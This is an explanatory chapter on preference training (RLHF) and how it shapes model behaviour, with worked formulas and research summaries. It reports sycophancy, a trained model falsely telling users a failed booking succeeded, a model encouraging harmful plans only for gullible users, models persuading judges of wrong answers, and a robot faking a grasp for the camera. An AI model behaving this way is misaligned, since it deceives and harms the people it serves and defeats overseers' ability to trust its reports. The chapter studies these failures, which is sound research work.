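The exponent is greater than 1 whenever $\alpha$ is positive, so training makes common responses more common even if they are no better. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.6, which gives an exponent of 3.4 when $\beta = 0.25$. Suppose a model tells four equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. After training, the probabilities are about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01.

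Much of the variety that training removes from a chat model's responses is still in the model. Researchers asked for five jokes with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this kind of request made the responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as an ordinary request did. A change of prompt can't restore something that the weights no longer contain, so at least this part of the loss is in how readily the model gives varied responses.

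Different companies' models have also become alike. For their 2025 study *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. They gave one of these, a request for a metaphor about time, to 25 models 50 times each. Nearly all the answers called time either a river or a weaver, with river the more common. Across a wider set of requests, the average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 71% to 82%, measured by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. People who ask a second chatbot for a new idea may therefore get the same one.

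Shared tastes among raters could produce this convergence, since each developer would be training towards the same typical answers. But the companies also train on much of the same internet text, and sometimes on output from each other's models. Comparing finished chat models can't separate these causes, so researchers would have to measure how similar the base models already were.

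## Approval and truth

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether a response is correct, whether raters approve of it, and how highly a reward model scores it, because developers usually want correct responses but collect judgements of approval and train on the reward model's scores. The Great Wall responses show how these can differ. Response G is the long apology that doesn't answer the question.

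| Response | True? | Score that raters' choices justify | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, friendly correction | Yes | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| B, warm agreement | No | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| C, curt correction | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| G, long apology | Makes no claim | 0 | 5 |

Approval diverges from truth while the rater is judging. A rater who prefers B may share the user's misconception, lack the time to check it, or find agreement more pleasant. InstructGPT's raters also had instructions to put helpfulness above truthfulness. The reward model's score diverges from approval later, when the model has to generalize from a limited number of comparisons to responses nobody ranked, such as G.

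Wen and colleagues consider errors like G's less harmful than B's, because people can reject a response like G when they see it but won't reject B if they approve of it.

B is an example of sycophancy, which means endorsing what a user believes or wants to hear when it is false or unwise. Agreement alone isn't sycophancy, since a model should agree with a user who writes that nobody can see the wall from the Moon.

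### When training raises agreement

Under the best policy for a given score, each response's probability changes by a factor of $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of $g$ is the rate of agreement. After training, this rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z}$$

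Subtracting the rate before training gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\ e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Since $Z$ is positive, training raises agreement exactly when the reference model's agreeing responses have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than its other responses. The formula for the change in agreement is the central result of Shapira and colleagues, whose $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here, so their exponent is $\beta r$. The same formula applies to any other behaviour, such as apologising or using bullet points.

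In the running example with $\beta = 1$, the values of $e^r$ are 4 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C, and their average under the SFT model is 4. Only B agrees, so the average of $g\,e^r$ is $0.3 \times 6 = 1.8$. The product of the averages of $g$ and $e^r$ is $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$, so the covariance is 0.6. Dividing by 4 gives a rise of 0.15, which takes agreement from 30% to 45%.

A second form of the result shows what the size of the rise depends on. Let $p$ be the original rate of agreement, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing and correcting responses. Then

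$$\text{rise} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $m_1$ is 6 and $m_0$ is 3.14. If the SFT model agreed only 1% of the time, with A and C in their old ratio, training at $\beta = 1$ would raise agreement to 1.9%, and training at $\beta = 0.25$ would raise it to 6.7%. A model that already corrects people firmly therefore has some protection against a biased score, though harder training weakens that protection.

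Because $m_0$ covers every correction the model gives, including the bad ones, training can increase agreement even when raters prefer a good correction to it. Suppose raters preferred the friendly correction to the warm agreement in 55% of comparisons, and still preferred it to the curt correction in 80%. Training at $\beta = 1$ would raise agreement slightly, from 30% to 30.9%, because agreement would gain more from the decline of the curt correction than it lost to the friendly one. At $\beta = 0.25$, the loss would be larger than the gain, and agreement would fall to 21%.

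Training can also increase agreement when corrections score higher on average, if developers train hard enough. Suppose every correction scores 1, one in twenty agreeing responses is unusually charming and scores 4, and the other agreeing responses score 0. Training at $\beta = 2$ reduces agreement. Training harder, at $\beta = 1$, gives the charming responses enough weight to increase it.

With very light training, only the average scores matter, and Shapira and colleagues trace these to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, agreeing responses have the higher average score exactly when their average log-odds of beating corrections, taken over all such pairs, is positive. B's log-odds are 0.41 against A and 1.79 against C, and weighting these by how often the SFT model gives A and C yields 0.80. Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. If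 they won 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but lost 99% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds would be about −0.1.

In principle, developers can cancel the effect by subtracting a penalty from the score of every response that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty that stops agreement from rising while changing the trained policy as little as possible:

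$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.65, which keeps B at 30% while A rises to 64% and C falls to 6%. The penalty prevents B from rising but doesn't lower it. It also requires a program that can recognise agreement and someone who knows which beliefs are false, and training may exploit the program's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues worked out the penalty only in theory, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty made the responses chosen by best-of-$n$ less sycophantic.

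### Whether raters reward agreement

The formula leaves open whether agreement scores higher. The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found all five sycophantic. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When users asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. One assistant could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" but discussed the poem as Sylvia Plath's when the user attributed it to her.

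To see whether human judgements could be responsible, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF for 23 features, and then predicted the raters' choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response the raters preferred. But no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and being truthful also helped.

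They then collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive endorsements of them with corrections. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because each endorsement was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The 95% figure may also be due as much to the curtness of the bare corrections as to the endorsements' agreement with the user.

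Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 responses reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy the researchers measured. Reinforcement learning increased some kinds of sycophancy in Claude 2, including repeating a user's mistakes, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage.

Shapira and colleagues directly compared the scores that publicly available reward models give to responses that endorse a user's error and responses that correct it. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and sampled 128 responses to each, half under an instruction to endorse the error and half under an instruction to correct it. The endorsements received a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

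The researchers then used best-of-$n$ to test whether these scores predicted behaviour. Selecting from more samples made the chosen response sycophantic more often on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher, and less often on the others. This supports the theory's prediction about direction, but the test is fairly easy to pass, because a reward model that scores endorsements from one language model higher will probably do the same with endorsements from another.

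More recent work finds less bias in human judgements. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta used a language model to grade how far responses agreed with users' claims and whether each claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of cases and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the two responses most often tied on agreeableness.

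Much of this preference was reasonable. When users made valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When they made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website, often rewarded agreement that they should have penalized, while Community Alignment's raters, who were recruited to express diverse values, didn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these datasets, but they warn that a reward model might learn from examples of justified agreement to reward agreement in general.

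Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't reliably solve the problem. The same researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write grading rubrics for them. The supportiveness rubric penalised responses that challenged the user's position. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a small Llama model trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics rewarded the opposite. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

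### Sycophancy before any rankings

The formula describes a change from the reference model, which may already be sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured how much of the sycophancy is already present in that model. They tested three open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. The first test measures how often the model gives in when a user challenges correct answers in mathematics and medicine. The second measures how often the model sides with an opinion the user has stated, where 50% would be neutral. The third scores personal advice for problems such as excessive validation and reluctance to give direct guidance.

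| Test | Model | Base | SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
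| Flatters in advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. On advice, nearly all the increase came before preference training, mostly from SFT. OLMo 3's largest jump on opinions, 11.7 points, came from its last stage of reinforcement learning, which used verifiable rewards.

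Yang and colleagues also looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that separates sycophantic answers from others, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Demonstrations and preference data activated it to a similar degree on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many demonstrations as preference examples. In all three models, the four datasets that activated it most were demonstrations. Persona-related demonstrations tended to activate it more than other demonstrations. The datasets with the strongest activation often described named people and used cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun".

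This is good evidence against blaming RLHF for sycophancy in general. However, the three models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers used DPO or a similar method on fixed comparisons, so the results may not apply to a model trained to raise the scores of its own samples. Many of the demonstrations also came from larger chat models that had gone through preference training, so human approval could have influenced the small models through the answers they imitated. Yang and colleagues couldn't check this, because the developers of those larger models don't publish their training data.

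The findings are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' formula, which predicts that preference training will increase sycophancy in some cases and reduce it in others. They also show that a developer who fixes only the rankings will leave most of the sycophancy in place.

### Feedback from users

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes models more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompts and ranks the responses, but they haven't tested this. They suggest that a rater who wrote the prompt will often share any misconception in it, and may therefore prefer a response that repeats the error. An independent rater is less likely to share the misconception. Chatbot users always rate answers to their own messages, so the conjecture would apply to their ratings.

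OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that brought the issue to public attention. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The update combined the new reward signal from thumbs ratings with other changes, including more recent data and adjustments to memory. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". The company also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI has not published a test that removes one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

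OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had doubts, which OpenAI overruled, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem.

The A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new version and liked it, were poorly suited to catching this fault. They relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the model had just been trained to improve, so a model that pleased people too much would have done well in both training and testing. The testers' vague unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval.

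By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

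A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on user reactions could have much worse effects. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool's output, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

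In another setting, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rated good advice highly, but a few gullible users gave high ratings to encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This would barely show in a test that averages over all users, since behaviour towards 2% of them can change the average by at most 2 percentage points. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

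Countermeasures only partly helped. When another model removed harmful conversations from the booking data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training set, did little to reduce harmful advice but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

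A user's messages reveal personal beliefs and weaknesses, which the model can use in its answer. The model has no such information about a paid rater who judges someone else's conversation, so it can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general. This protection disappears if raters hold the conversations themselves, as they did for HH-RLHF. Williams and colleagues used simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour, so their experiment can't show how often models would learn such behaviour in practice. It does show that a small group of users is enough to teach it if the model can identify them.

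### Convincing people of wrong answers

Many paid raters can still make the same mistakes, especially when an answer is hard to check. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches a model to exploit such mistakes, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

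The researchers trained a Llama 2 model on the reading task in two ways, once with a reward model built for this task and once with a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study showed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge responses from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten.

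| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. False approvals rose by about 24 percentage points in reading and 18 in programming. Less effort from the judges doesn't explain the rise, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the judges'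 own tests.

In 2026, however, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the reading experiment's code and found serious problems. Their report, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, describes two. The training program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, although the stories average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that in 86–88% of cases the shortened text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument.

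To apply the covariance formula to such a set-up, let $g$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the reward model doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, both have the same average $e^{r/\beta}$, the covariance is zero, and no amount of training will improve accuracy. Persuasive arguments still score higher, so training makes the model more persuasive. The model also had little chance of finding the right answer in the first place. In the rerun of the original set-up, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

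Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%. To separate the causes, they also ran the new model with the stories cut as before. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of why accuracy hadn't improved in the original. But even in this run accuracy didn't fall as the score rose, which means the change of model or the added reasoning also affected the result.

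Wen and colleagues defend the design as realistic and stand by their conclusion that the misleading behaviour was unintended. They argue that people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. The first argument is reasonable for the reward model, which stands in for a hurried judge, although the original paper didn't mention that the reward model was never given the story. The argument doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the model that answers the questions. A company that can't afford to train on long texts would do better to use shorter ones than to use questions with the evidence removed.

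Chandna and colleagues reran only part of the original work, leaving out the human study, the version with the task-specific reward model and the programming experiment. The task-specific reward model had the same blind spot. The programming experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Nobody has measured how much this contributed.

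The human results therefore remain valid as measurements, since real people did approve more of the trained models' wrong answers. But they no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The reading result applies when a model can't find the truth and its judge can't check for it. In the rerun, both had the full text, and telling the truth was the easier way to get a high score. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in practice.

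### How sycophantic models are in 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 recent models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Llama, with 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement with a doubtful claim. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models. The average rate was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

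Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models when the researchers added a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, as an assistant with a memory might. The average increase was 7.0 points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The increase involves no further training, so better rankings alone may not prevent it. The profiles were synthetic and the messages were meant to be difficult, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often real users encounter the problem.

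Measured rates of sycophancy also depend heavily on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that SycEval, the pushback test that Yang and colleagues used, varies the timing and strength of the user's objection together, so their effects are hard to separate. The paper also cites work showing that models respond quite differently when a user asks a question instead of making an assertion. Most such tests rely on an AI judge that nobody has checked against human judgments of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did check theirs, and it matched human labels on about 92% of examples.

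There is little sign that competition is making models more sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. They also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest or give to charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with a chatbot of about average sycophancy, which offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Others used a version instructed to be more sycophantic, which they found less useful and less enjoyable.

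This seems to conflict with the GPT-4o update, which early users liked. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be about as agreeable as people want, in which case making them more agreeable would put people off. But their participants were asking for help with a specific decision, while ChatGPT's users also come for company and reassurance, and may welcome more agreement when they do.

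The chatbot also brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted that it would drive them further apart. Even the more sycophantic version didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot. The advice still contained facts and some counterarguments, and people seem to have allowed for the flattery. Those who rarely used AI moved less towards the other side, perhaps because they were less used to discounting the flattery.

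## How this differs from learning by acting in an environment

In other kinds of reinforcement learning, a system acts in an environment and observes how the environment changes as a result before acting again. The environment can be a game, a simulated robot's surroundings or a computer on which a model runs programs. With human feedback, a rater who compares two answers about a walking route reads the directions but doesn't find out what happens to people who follow them. If the path turns out to be closed, the training doesn't reflect that.

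### One response or many actions

Ouyang and colleagues call InstructGPT's training set-up a "bandit environment". It presents a random customer prompt, receives one response, returns a reward based on the reward model's score and ends the episode. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. Pulling a lever brings a payout but doesn't change the machine or decide which machine the gambler faces next. Leaving out the KL penalty, the policy tries to maximise

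$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where the prompt $x$ doesn't depend on anything the model did before.

In a fuller environment, the situation at step $t$ is a state $s_t$. The agent, meaning the system that acts, receives an observation of the state and chooses an action $a_t$. The action affects which state comes next:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over all $T$ steps:

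$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If it is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, define preference training as the special case with a single step. They add that an agent in an environment often observes only part of the state. A coding agent, for instance, knows the contents of only the files it has opened.

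One can object that a chat model also acts many times, because each token is an action. The state is then the text so far, and a 500-token response is a sequence of 500 actions with a score at the end. PPO's value function and per-token KL penalty treat a response in this way. The description is mathematically correct, but the next state is always the old text with one more token:

$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t) \quad \text{with probability } 1$$

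The state therefore contains only the prompt and the model's own output. If the model begins its answer about the Great Wall with "Yes", the next state is the prompt followed by "Yes", and nothing in it shows that "Yes" was a mistake. If the model instead queries a search engine, the next state includes a page someone else wrote, which may contradict what the model was about to write.

### Two separate questions

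Whether actions change what the model observes next is one question. Whether the reward comes from a judgement or from a check is another. A check is a procedure such as a unit test, which runs part of a program and compares the result with the correct one. All four combinations exist:

| | Reward from a judgement | Reward from a check |
|---|---|---|
| One response ends the episode | Ranked chat answers | Mathematics problems with an answer checker |
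| Actions change what comes next | Simulated robot that people judge from video clips | Coding agent that runs tests |

Training on mathematics problems with checked answers is like training a coding agent in that the reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but the model still writes one response and stops, as it does in chat RLHF. Zhang, Geng and colleagues therefore group rule-based answer checking with preference training as a one-step problem.

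Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe it, a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs unit tests. The method needs no reward model, and many versions also do without a value function. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average:

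$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no correct one.

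A check also covers only what its author chose to test. The answer checker tests only the final answer, not the reasoning, so a wrong argument that ends in the right number earns full reward. The programming reward used by Wen and colleagues had the same weakness because it covered only the two simplest tests for each problem.

### Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues combined an environment with human judgement. Their agents performed eight simulated robotics tasks and played seven Atari games. The simulator or game determined what happened after each action, but the agents received neither the game score nor the robots' usual reward. The researchers also removed the signal that an episode had ended, because a robot could have learned from it that falling over was bad.

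Three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy acted in the environment and learned to increase the reward that a reward model predicted.
2. A program selected pairs of video clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person chose the better clip, marked them as equal or declined to compare them.
3. The reward model learned from these choices.

The reward model used the Bradley–Terry formula and scored each clip by summing the predicted rewards for its steps, so one judgement about a whole clip helps set the predicted reward for each step. The researchers usually trained three reward models, averaged their predictions and asked people about the clips on which the three disagreed most, although on some tasks choosing clips this way did worse than choosing them at random. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes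 even when the better clip is obvious.

Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, agents performed nearly as well on all the robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated error-free ones to equally efficient. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons worked better than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

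The Atari results were more mixed. After 5,500 human comparisons, the agents had learned a good deal in most games, but the Qbert agent never got past the first level. Short clips of that game are hard to interpret. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random seldom passes another car, so it can learn little from the score. Raters tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their judgements outperformed one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's score.

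The method's main purpose was to teach behaviour for which nobody had a reward. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), these took a person less than an hour, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours hand-writing a reward formula for a backflip, but the resulting flip was less elegant. People can recognise behaviour that they would struggle to specify and could not demonstrate, since nobody can show a one-legged robot which forces to apply.

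When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. Some agents learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, which is one reason its training needed a penalty for moving away from those models.

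Raters in these experiments saw the results of the actions, such as whether the robot landed on its foot, whereas chat raters usually see only the advice and not its results. But even seeing the outcome can mislead raters. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

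### Conversations, web searches and simulated outcomes

In a longer conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last one, so the conversation can serve as an environment. Whether it does during training depends on the set-up. If developers take a recorded conversation, sample several alternatives for one message and have people rank them, the earlier messages are part of the prompt, and the model never receives the user's reply to each alternative. If the model instead talks to a live or simulated user and receives a reward later, its messages change what it observes. The user is then the environment and may also supply the reward. The models that Williams and colleagues trained this way learned to manipulate gullible users.

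WebGPT, the 2021 OpenAI system whose comparison data appeared in the studies of length bias, is similar to the simulated robot. It answered questions using a text-based web browser, where it could send search queries, follow links and quote passages. Each action changed the text it saw next, but its reward model learned from people's comparisons of finished answers with their quoted sources. On the Great Wall question, a model with a browser could discover its error before answering, and the rater would have a passage to check the answer against, though the rater might still prefer a pleasant answer with a weak source.

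In a third hard case, the model still gives a single response, but the evaluator judges it later. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a model simulates what might happen after a user follows the advice, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing this outcome. A shopper may be pleased to hear that a product has a certain feature, but disappointed to find after buying it that it doesn't. In three advisory settings, including shopping, models trained this way served users better than models trained with ordinary RLHF. The method needs no real environment, but the simulated consequences can be wrong. If the simulator also wrongly treats the path as open, the simulated walker will arrive without trouble.

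These cases show that the timing of a judgement matters as well as its source. A person's report of what happened is better evidence than a prediction of it, even though both are opinions.

### One repair under two kinds of training

Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program that fails one of its tests. Five faults could explain the failure. The model gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% from the code alone, and we assume these are accurate.

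In chat RLHF, the model writes several complete repairs with explanations, and a rater ranks them. If the model can give only one repair and has no further clues, the best it can do is correct the most likely fault, which works 40% of the time. Even a perfect reward wouldn't raise this figure. And if the rater doesn't run the code, the ranking depends on how plausible each explanation sounds.

A coding agent can correct the most likely fault, run the tests and, if one still fails, undo the change and try the next most likely one. It succeeds within two attempts 70% of the time and within three attempts 85% of the time. This gain comes from observing the test results, so an agent that could run the tests would have it even if its reward in training had come from people ranking its finished repairs.

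Under either kind of training, a policy learns only from what it tries. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) points out that if an agent explores badly, all its clips look alike and a person comparing them can't teach it much. That paper therefore started with demonstrations, as chat training does. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) instead trains one reward model on both kinds of feedback at once. The model learns to rate good demonstrations above anything the agent does and failed ones below. With a limited amount of simulated feedback, this worked better than learning from demonstrations first and preferences afterwards.

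A language model's original training teaches it sensible behaviour, so it rarely wastes attempts on nonsense, but it also rarely tries anything unusual. Acting in an environment doesn't solve this by itself. If a repair takes ten correct decisions in a row and the agent makes each correctly half the time, only one run in 1,024 earns the reward.

**Credit for single steps.** Suppose an agent spends 40 steps opening files, editing them and running tests, and then passes the final check. The simplest method gives every step equal credit, including any spent on the wrong file. The tokens of a chat response present the same problem, but it is worse in long tasks. Partial results can help, because if an edit raises the number of passing tests from seven to nine, it probably deserves credit. But an agent rewarded for partial progress can also learn to collect that reward without finishing the job.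 Human judgement can assign credit more precisely than a final check, since Christiano and colleagues' raters judged a second or two of behaviour at a time.

An agent that acts in an environment can learn to recover from its mistakes. If it edits the wrong file, the tests fail again. If it then finds the right file and succeeds, training makes the steps it took to recover more likely. ALVINN, the van-steering network from the section on demonstrations, never had such examples. Chat RLHF also trains a model on its own mistakes, but the model gets no outside signal of a mistake in the middle of a response. It has to detect the mistake itself, and a rater may prefer a fluent answer to one that stops to correct itself. Acting also carries the risk of mistakes that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

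When a model's repair to a program is tested, the result depends on how the program runs, not on what the model or a rater believes. But the result gives no information about anything the tests don't cover, including whether the user wanted the program to do something else. A rater who knows the user's purpose can notice when a repair passes every test but doesn't do what the user needs.

### The argument for learning from experience

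Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human judgement limits what a system can learn. Both are leading researchers in reinforcement learning. Fortune (2026) describes David Silver, who left Google DeepMind to found a start-up, as often considered one of the method's most dogmatic proponents. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In RLHF, an expert looks at an action and decides whether it is good before anyone has seen its consequences. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement".
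2. A system trained on such judgements can't discover a strategy that is better than its raters realise, because they will mark it down.
3. Consequences don't depend on what raters realise. A material is strong or weak when someone tests it, whatever experts expected.
4. To go far beyond human knowledge, systems therefore need rewards from the environment, which Silver and Sutton call grounded rewards.

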